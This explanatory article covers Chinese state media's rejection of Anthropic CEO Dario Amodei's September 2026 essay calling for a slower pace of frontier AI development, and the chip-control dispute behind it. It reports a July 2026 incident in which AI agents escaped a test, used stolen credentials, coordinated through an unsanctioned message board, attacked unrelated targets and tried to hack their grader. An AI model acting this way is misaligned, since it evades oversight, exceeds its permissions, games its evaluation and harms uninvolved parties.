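# Chinese state media's rejection of Anthropic's September 2026 call to slow AI development

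## Background: the week before the exchange and China's state press

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he asked AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities and urged the US government to tighten its measures against China's AI industry. Within days China's foreign ministry and two state newspapers, the Global Times and China Daily, rejected the essay as an attempt to contain a competitor. The dispute began less than two weeks before President Donald Trump was due to receive President Xi Jinping at the White House.

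In the title, "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, new in July 2026, was one such model. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

### From the July incident to the summit plans

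In July 2026 AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one) got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and had found secret information that could help them cheat in the test (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026). Investigators from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026; InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*,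 2026).

Amodei later gave this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The slogan predates his essay, which links to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, and wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The safety argument therefore had support at rival companies weeks before Amodei combined it with a list of measures against China. This counts against the idea that he made it up as a pretext, but doesn't show what he meant to achieve by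 combining the two.

On Tuesday 8 September, at the start of the week that led to the essay, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was quitting the AI industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining (the first large stage of building a model). He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, because researchers who can see the hazards carry on, believing that a competitor will move faster if they stop. He did not accuse either company of faking that work, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit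 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon on X less than an hour and a half later and agreed with him. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) objects that such figures are subjective, since they combine a seemingly arbitrary percentage with a possibly equally arbitrary period. The objection is fair, as Hubinger himself offered the number as a personal view. But his reply shows that a senior employee still at Anthropic held these fears, which makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

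Amodei's essay followed at 10 a.m. US Eastern time on Saturday the 12th. Mok, citing the news site Axios, reports that the heads of three competing AI developers had backed it by evening. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, responded at 7 p.m. and was the most guarded. He called the direction correct but said the details needed working through, and he pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. The lines Axios quoted set no limit or date, so they show little more than agreement on a direction. Mok thought the messages looked almost coordinated. He did not doubt the men's sincerity outright but noted that they all had large commercial and political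 stakes in the matter. Chinese critics would raise the same suspicion much more forcefully.

On Sunday 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, President Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that America was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported the remarks for the Associated Press that afternoon in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Some later reports date them to the 14th, including the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Trump opposed a slowdown but accepted that some regulation was needed, without giving specifics. In June he had signed an executive order under which the federal government could vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release.

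Others in Washington were hardly closer to Amodei's position. The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI executives that they were setting the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with industry leaders, but he did not want America to lose its edge over China. The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, did call for slowing down, but Superville and Tang note that neither he nor Johnson named a concrete step. Two days later, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

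The plan that Chinese state media attacked was a company executive's, and the American government had not adopted it. President Trump had rejected a slowdown before the Global Times editorial became international news on 14 September. His objection was nearly the opposite of the newspaper's. He feared that America would lose its lead over China by slowing down, while the Global Times, which Reuters quoted at length, described the essay as a way of preserving American dominance.

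Amodei told CBS News on the 13th that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Coxon was more hopeful on television the same day. He expected Chinese researchers working on the same technology to see the same problems, and thought that "mutual slowing" should be easy to arrange. Trump and Xi were to meet on 24 September, and The Straits Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two governments planned to discuss the safety risks of frontier AI before then, in mid-September.

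### The vocabulary of the quarrel

Much of the argument between Amodei and his Chinese critics depends on a few terms from trade policy and engineering. The first is chip export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, or the equipment that makes them, to buyers in particular countries. Since 2022, American rules have required a licence to sell China Nvidia's H100, a processor that developers use to train large models. Washington has revised the list of restricted chips several times since, adding some and removing others, but its reasoning has stayed much the same: training a frontier model takes thousands of such chips, so a country that cannot buy them should fall behind.

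Developers can get around this through remote access. A developer in Beijing can rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and instructions over the internet, and receive a trained model back. No chip enters China, so a rule that covers only hardware shipments does not apply.

Distillation is an ordinary technique in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released a set of small models that it had trained on answers from its own large model, R1. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. American developers generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build rivals, and some of them accuse Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale. If the accusation is right, distillation can partly undermine export controls, because a company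 that trains on a rival's model gets some of the benefit of the computing power used to build it.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Alibaba's Qwen models are a well-known Chinese example; Chinese writers usually call them "open source". Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, runs only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, so the company can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Chinese commentators see this openness as a benefit to poorer countries and small firms, but it also complicates a regulator's efforts to slow AI development.

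In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023, as measured by an index that combines many tests. In September, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest models, which were American.

### Who speaks for China?

Foreign headlines often turn a sentence from a Chinese newspaper into "China says". Sometimes that is nearly right, and it is worth knowing when.

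The Global Times is a tabloid in both style and format, and belongs to the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party. Its Chinese edition, launched in 1993, sells nationalist coverage of world affairs to a mass domestic readership. Its English edition, launched in 2009, aims to provoke foreign readers. China Daily, which is more sedate, belongs to the party's Central Propaganda Department (officially the "Publicity Department" in English). It has published in English since 1981 for diplomats, business people and officials abroad, and for years it paid American newspapers to carry its supplements. In 2020 the US State Department designated the Global Times and China Daily's American distributor as foreign missions, saying that the Chinese government effectively controls them.

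The party appoints the senior editors, and propaganda officials send instructions on what to cover, what to leave alone and which wording to use, rather than dictating each article. Within those limits editors choose their own subjects and tone, and the Global Times has a record of testing how far it can go. In 2016 China's internet regulator reprimanded its website over a readers' poll on taking Taiwan by force. This suggests that not everything the paper publishes is government policy, though it probably would not campaign for long against a line the leadership had settled.

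The type of text matters at least as much as the outlet that publishes it. In this dispute, ministry statements have the most authority. When a foreign ministry spokesperson answers a question at the regular press briefing, the answer is the government's public position, and a phrase that recurs over months is a good guide to policy. But spokespeople often speak only because a journalist asked, and they keep to general language. The foreign ministry also doesn't write China's AI regulations; the Cyberspace Administration of China leads on most of them. A briefing therefore shows what Beijing wants the world to hear on the subject, but not what Chinese negotiators would accept in private.

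An editorial is unsigned and gives the newspaper's institutional view. A Global Times editorial shows that the propaganda authorities find a line of criticism acceptable and probably welcome it, but not that any ministry has adopted it or that Xi has approved it. The same words in a People's Daily editorial would carry much more weight, because that paper speaks for the party's leadership in a way that the Global Times, its tabloid offshoot, does not.

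Signed opinion pieces carry even less weight. The author may be a professor, a retired official or a foreigner, and China Daily often prints a note that the views are the author's own. Because editors chose to publish the piece, a reader can infer that the opinion is permissible in public, but little more from a single article. Several articles in one week that made the same argument in the same phrases would be a reason to suspect an organised campaign.

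The evidence in news reports lies mainly in which foreign critics the reporter quotes and what the reporter leaves out. When a report reproduces an official document or a leader's speech, it has the same authority as that text, and a careful reader checks the original.

Reuters correctly attributed the "Cold War playbook" charge to an editorial in the Global Times, a tabloid it described as "state-backed", and not to the Chinese government. The same story reported that American and Chinese officials were planning to discuss frontier AI risks that month, which suggests that the editorial was not Beijing's full position on the subject.

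## What Amodei's essay asked for, including its measures against China

*We Must Pace the Frontier* opens with medicine. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He then warns that people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems, that criminals and terrorists could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the economy could suffer serious disruption. Anthropic's policy since its founding had been to build AI carefully while succeeding commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety. Amodei no longer thinks this is enough. He wants AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, though he expects that progress "will still seem fast".

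In January 2026, eight months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei considered one impossible. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple for anyone to suppress, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Puel (2026) pointed out the reversal in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, which introduces a French translation of the September essay. Amodei himself had therefore made one of the main objections to slowing down, and it was largely about China. He could hardly call for a slowdown without answering it, which helps to explain why his September essay on safety includes a trade policy.

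### Why now and not in 2023

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, which he considers the main reason AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He thinks it is beginning across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". The rest of the essay asks companies to pace themselves, but "if at all" allows for giving up automated AI research altogether.

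The second is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he is worried by how the agents behaved. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. Extrapolating from the incident, he fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His claim that the problem is not OpenAI's alone has better support, because he can point to similar, milder incidents at his own company.

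The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had already called for a pause in an open letter in 2023. Amodei still thinks this made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have made good use of the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to solve the alignment problems of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do have the faults that researchers need to understand. If a slowdown bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and researchers used the time to advance alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

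The bacteria comparison is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about the other purposes a slowdown might serve. Laws, inspection bodies and agreements between governments take years to build, and building them doesn't require experiments on a capable model. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

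### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside assessors, whom he calls embedded evaluators, the same kind of ongoing access as its employees. He names METR, which investigated the July incident, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. Amodei regards this as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, since outsiders who see only the finished product cannot tell how a company made it.

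Anthropic's promise to let evaluators watch is the only step it committed to alone, and it wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Puel calls the commitment the first unilateral one of its kind by an AI laboratory, but a modest one. It is modest because Anthropic did not promise to train its next model any more slowly.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The objection about penalties seems right for the voluntary version of the scheme, but it would be much weaker if governments legally required embedded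 evaluators, as Amodei asks, and fined companies that didn't comply.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate by agreeing on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. His description of this step does not specify a limit or a way to measure the rate, and he left proposed principles for legislation to a sequel in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

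The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible". Amodei warns that compliance will be hard to verify. *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort from the start and asked for no measures against any country. Amodei put international agreement last, treated it as the most doubtful step, and paired it with restrictions on China, the country whose agreement he would most need. The Global Times later called this a contradiction.

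### The lead over China as a limit on the slowdown

In the essay, Amodei answers the January objection by proposing a limit on how far American companies may slow down. As quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, he writes that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slow by more than that, he writes, projects associated with the party, which are not pacing themselves, "will pull ahead".

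The most quoted passage of the essay, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reproduces in full, describes what would happen if China took the lead in AI. Amodei agrees with US Treasury Secretary Bessent that this "would pose grave danger" to America and everyone else. He argues that the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if they escaped those risks, he writes, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

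A Global Times report of 14 September, which People's Daily republished online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), opens with the "grave danger" claim but attributes it to Amodei alone. The omission of Bessent matters a little because Amodei was endorsing a view that a member of President Trump's cabinet already held, at a time when he needed the administration's help with the rest of his plan.

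Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also asked for a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Shultz also quotes him calling for action against "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries" and for stronger security at the AI companies. Amodei forecast that such measures would widen America's lead over three to five years.

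The measures against China are closely tied to the slowdown. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at only seven months. If American companies may slow only by the amount of their lead, seven months is not enough. Either China has to slow down as well or the lead has to grow, and the measures are his way of making it grow. He also promises that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Unless China agrees to slow down too, that can only be true if something else holds Chinese developers back at the same time.

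Three to five years is a long wait, though, when the dangerous swarm may be 6 to 12 months away. A country that used its whole lead for safety work would end up level with its competitor, in the kind of close race that Anthropic had warned against in May. Amodei sets the lead as an upper limit, so companies could use much less than that, but then they would gain less time.

Amodei discussed China again the day after publication, in an interview with Jo Ling Kent published by CBS News as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He called the exponential pace of AI development a "warning sign" and described the possibility that China would not slow down as his proposal's toughest dilemma. He also said that he had "a hawkish position on China". According to Shultz, the only agreement Amodei thought America and China could probably reach was a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, because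 "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz took offence at the "even", but the treaty's narrow scope matters more. Although the treaty would be worth having, it would leave both countries free to build more capable models as fast as they liked.

### How well does the essay support "grave danger"?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model on difficult mathematics while the other has AI running in more of its factories and vehicles. Drones also need minerals, components, factories, trained crews and supply lines, none of which come from a high benchmark score. A seven-month lead on an index of tests might therefore be a large military advantage or none. This gap is serious because Amodei relies on the idea of a lead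 both for his claim about danger and for his rule about how far companies may slow.

Bauschard also argues, less fairly, that Amodei fears AI escaping human control in general but assumes it will stay obedient when a Chinese government has it. The passage Bauschard quotes covers both cases, since the first danger in it is that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks. He also cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics that is more troubling for Amodei. It warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. The bigger lead that would give American companies more time to be careful could therefore also give China a reason to act early.

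Shultz objects to the alignment half of the claim. He says Amodei implies, without offering evidence, that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and credits American companies with care they have not shown. The second objection is hard to answer from the essay, because "carefully preventing" is a poor description of an industry in which, by Amodei's own account, a swarm of one company's agents had just carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

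Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months earlier on 14 May, had offered some evidence on the first point. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American comparison models. That difference is large, but it concerns misuse by people, so it is poor evidence for Amodei's September claim that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their systems.

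### Old demands and new ones

Almost none of the trade measures were new. In testimony to the US Senate in December 2025, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra argued that China invested heavily in energy, talent and computing power but lagged meaningfully only in computing power (Chhabra, 2025). He also said that Chinese laboratories were using distillation. The January essay made the same argument about chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in the meantime.

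The May paper contains the full programme and the reasoning that the September essay mostly omits. In it, Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few chips, and that they stay close to the frontier through loopholes. On smuggling, it cited federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. On remote access, it cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It also accused Chinese laboratories of setting up thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers for distillation.

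Anthropic proposed tighter controls, bigger enforcement budgets, a law making clear that such distillation is illegal, and more sharing of information among American laboratories and with the government. It expected some of these measures to reinforce one another, since a laboratory needs a minimum of computing power to make good use of another model's answers. It also urged the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI abroad, so that other countries would not come to depend on Chinese systems. This aim is commercial as well as strategic, which makes it easier for Chinese critics to see the whole programme as industrial policy.

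Anthropic kept making the same demands up to the summer. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported on 16 July that the company was urging tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were quickly catching up through unauthorised distillation. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that helped persuade Amodei to slow down. The measures against China therefore cannot have been a response to the break-in, though in September Amodei gave them an additional purpose.

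The purpose of the American lead changed most between the May paper and the September essay. In May, Anthropic hoped the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, chiefly so that democracies could set the rules for AI and China would get dangerous capabilities later. Anthropic also argued that a "neck-and-neck" race would tempt companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. One heading in the paper said that close competition "risks disincentivizing responsible AI", but Anthropic did not ask American companies to slow down or propose that anyone use a lead to wait. In September, Amodei proposed using the lead to do so. The 12 to 24 months would also provide the "extra year or two" he wanted for alignment research, though he may not have planned it that way.

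The embedded evaluators and the limits on the rate of progress were also new. Anthropic had already supported dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety "when possible", and had said that such talks go best when America is far ahead. Amodei's plan included talks between governments, but he still thought they would go best with America far ahead.

### Ding's criticism of Anthropic's view of China

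Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, had attacked the May paper about two weeks after it came out. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded and compares the company to a church that doesn't question its beliefs and is unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. Most of his argument also applies to the September essay, because it relies on much the same view of China.

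Ding's main subject is time. Anthropic treats the next two years as decisive, but Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI (roughly, AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything) in 2026 or 2027, and that the date later became 2028. Ding jokes that the technology is always two years away. This is his weakest point, because Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to have arrived by 2028, a delay of about a year, and AI progress has accelerated since he wrote.

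Ding is much stronger on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. Anthropic claimed that a regime could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", but Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. China also doesn't seem especially quick at adopting what it invents. Its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate, even though it has large cloud computing companies.

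The case for export controls depends partly on how quickly AI spreads. The controls offer an early advantage but have drawbacks later, because they push China to build its own chip industry and supply chains that future controls cannot reach. The early advantage is very valuable if AI determines the balance of power by 2028, but if that takes ten years or more, the drawbacks have time to take effect.

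Anthropic's answer to criticism of the chip controls is better than the word "dogma" suggests. China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began, so they did not create that ambition. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which estimated that Huawei would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also replies in its paper to the objection that scarcity will make Chinese laboratories more inventive, arguing that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power. It adds that Chinese AI executives complain about the shortage of chips. On this subject, at least, Ding is too sweeping when he accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence.

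Anthropic has much less to offer on diffusion. It treats adoption as a contest separate from model quality, and allows that China might win with slightly weaker AI used more widely. But Ding has evidence that China is behind in adoption, and Anthropic's scenario in which China pulls ahead rests mainly on Beijing's plans and subsidies. Anthropic could reply that AI, unlike electricity, may speed up its own adoption. Ding considers this and describes an OpenAI project in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". One small project can't show how quickly armies will adopt AI, and the history of electricity may not either.

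Ding's complaint about closed minds fits one sentence of the May paper rather well. Anthropic wrote that the main voices in China calling export controls futile "seem to be CCP officials and state media", and that they were probably trying to influence American policy. Their motives have no bearing on whether the controls work, though Anthropic may well be right about them, and Ding is neither an official nor a state journalist. Chinese newspapers would soon dismiss Amodei's safety argument in the same way, by pointing to what he stood to gain.

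The disagreement that matters most for the September plan is about cooperation. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he thinks tighter chip controls will undermine the safety talks Anthropic says it wants. He accepts that the trade-off may be worth it but wants the company to acknowledge it. After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". The reasoning, given in the May paper, is that China will be more willing to make concessions to a country far ahead of it. That is possible, but Ding raises a practical difficulty. Governments might one day verify an agreement using checks built into chips to monitor what developers use them for. If Chinese developers have to train their models on Huawei's chips because America will not sell them Nvidia's, checks built into Nvidia's chips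 will not show whether China has slowed down.

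## The Global Times: the plan as a way to contain China

Ding thought that tighter chip controls would undermine the safety talks Anthropic wanted, and asked the company to acknowledge the tradeoff. The Global Times noticed the same tension but concluded, much more harshly, that Amodei was using safety as an excuse to hold China back. The newspaper made this case in several texts over six days. Foreign coverage tends to treat them as one, although they differ in standing and in some of their arguments.

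### The commentary that Reuters called an editorial

The earliest Global Times piece was a short, unsigned commentary in Chinese. Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's party committee, reposted it on the afternoon of 13 September, less than twenty hours after the essay appeared, and credited the Global Times' social media account. Beijing Daily's headline, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), means roughly "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script".

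The commentary first says that the proposal looks like a stand against *neijuan*, or "involution", a popular Chinese word for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. The Chinese government campaigns against involution in industries such as electric cars, so this would be praise if the author meant it. But the commentary then says that a close reading reveals clauses for containing China hidden throughout the essay. It lists a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and protection of model weights (a model's trained parameters) against theft. Under the plan, it says, America would first cut off China's supplies to open up a gap and then seek conditional talks on slowing down together. The author sees the same thinking in Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI without China.

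The author also grants that rapid progress has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control of the technology, and calls these a problem for all humanity. So the Global Times did not dispute the danger Amodei described, at least in general terms, but it objected to his remedy and questioned his motives.

This commentary is the text that Reuters called an editorial. Every line that Reuters quoted from the newspaper, in the story The Straits Times carried, translates a sentence of the commentary, and none comes from the newspaper's English report on the essay. The word "editorial" fits an unsigned text that gives the paper's view, but the Global Times also publishes formal editorials labeled *sheping*, and the repost does not carry that label. Stan describes the text as a commentary that circulated on WeChat. A quick social media post probably deserves a little less weight than a *sheping*,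 even if the same newsroom is responsible for both.

The headline's "tech right" is an odd label for Amodei. Americans mostly use it for technology investors and executives, such as David Sacks, who side with President Trump and dislike regulation. It suits Elon Musk better, and he endorsed the essay. A reader in Beijing who saw only the headline would think the plan came from Trump's allies, but Trump rejected the plan the same day the headline ran, a day after the plan appeared.

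### The English news report and the later investigation

The Global Times published its news report, based on interviews with Chinese experts, in English just after midnight on 14 September. Only Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms and technology policy, argues in the report that Amodei wants cooperation and containment at the same time. Liu Shaoshan and Xiao Qian talk mainly about commercial motives. Stan wrote incorrectly that the newspaper had gathered all three to make Xiang's argument. The report also includes a commerce ministry statement about distillation, issued days before the essay came out.

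On 18 September, Global Times published a much longer article, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), which it presented as an investigation. The reporters concluded that the American executives had an "ulterior motive - maintaining market dominance". Their evidence was mostly about Anthropic's business dealings. The company was preparing to raise $100 billion in a public share sale at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay came out the day after those plans became known. Anthropic had also signed contracts for computing power worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services over ten years. Liang Huaixin, a national security researcher at the University of International Business and Economics, connected this to China, telling the newspaper that Amodei's demands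 were meant to "consolidate technological hegemony".

The investigation quotes Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, as saying that China, as the world's largest and most open supplier of AI, has "long ceased to be a variable that can be 'excluded'". Five days earlier, the newspaper's unsigned commentary had used almost exactly the same sentence in Chinese, including the quotation marks around "excluded", but had called China only *one of* the largest and most open suppliers. Wang may have helped write the commentary, or liked the line and repeated it, or a reporter may have attributed to him words he didn't say. Whatever the explanation, the investigation presented the newspaper's own opinion as an outside expert's, so the quotation shouldn't count as an independent view.

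The Global Times had taken the same general line before Amodei published his essay. On 6 August, *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (Suo, 2026), an interview on the newspaper's Chinese website about an American article on AI and cyberattacks, quoted a Global Times editorial (*sheping*) of 23 July. The editorial compared the Chinese approach to AI with nuclear energy and the American one with nuclear weapons. It rejected "zero-sum thinking" and said that American technology barriers had failed to hold China back. The newspaper therefore already had an argument about American containment when Amodei published, which helps to explain how it could respond within hours. Having the argument ready doesn't make the response wrong, since Amodei was asking for more of the barriers that the newspaper had complained about in July.

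### The argument step by step

Xiang calls Amodei's argument "biased and contradictory". Put together with the commentary's conclusion, his reasoning runs as follows.

1. Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation.
2. Amodei also asks for restrictions on chips, computing power and models, in order to slow China down and widen America's lead.
3. Someone who sincerely wanted China's cooperation would not try to hold China back.
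4. So Amodei's case for safety serves American dominance.

Neither Xiang nor the commentary states the claim about sincerity, but the argument depends on it. Without that claim, the argument shows only that Amodei wants two things that may be hard to achieve together.

The newspaper is right about what the essay proposes. Amodei writes that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly", and the English report quotes the sentence in full. If containment means deliberately holding back a rival's development, Amodei proposed containment in AI, and his defenders gain nothing by avoiding the word. But the commentary is wrong to call the clauses hidden, because Amodei stated them openly and explained their purpose.

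The best evidence against the conclusion is a personal column published on 14 September by Hu Xijin, editor-in-chief of the Global Times until 2021. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, Hu (2026) calls the slowdown a cage for Chinese AI and Amodei the most anti-Chinese figure in the American industry. Yet he also believes that Amodei wants to remove the risks, which Hu thinks are really appearing inside the laboratories of Anthropic and OpenAI. He mentions that nearly everyone he knows who uses the AI agent OpenClaw keeps it on a separate computer, so that it can't get at their private data or bank passwords. In his view, Amodei is trying to deal with an urgent danger and a Chinese competitor at once.

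Hu is plainly unsympathetic to Amodei, which makes this concession somewhat more credible. It also fits the record better than his old newspaper's version. Amodei has said for years that he fears both AI and China, so the evidence that he wants an American lead doesn't show that his fear of AI is a pretext. It is equally possible that the lead serves the safety plan, since in the essay the lead gives American companies room to slow down.

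Anthropic's behaviour could help show which of these readings is right, so the investigation of 18 September is more useful than the commentary. If Anthropic kept building as fast as before while China fell further behind, the Global Times would look right. Citing The Wall Street Journal, the reporters point out that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. That was true, but it was weak evidence, because only six days had passed since the essay, and Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown and never promised to go first. The computing contracts are awkward for him, but they don't settle the matter either, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers, train bigger models or study the safety of existing ones.

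### Can a country contain a rival and still bargain with it?

The charge of contradiction fails if the claim about sincerity is false, and the history of the Cold War suggests that it is. Li Yuhua's commentary for Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), reports that Amodei compared a limit on the speed of frontier AI to the strategic arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those talks opened in 1969 and produced their first agreements in 1972. Throughout them, Washington and its allies kept restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Each government was trying to weaken the other, but both had a reason to bargain even without goodwill, because neither could expect to survive a nuclear war.

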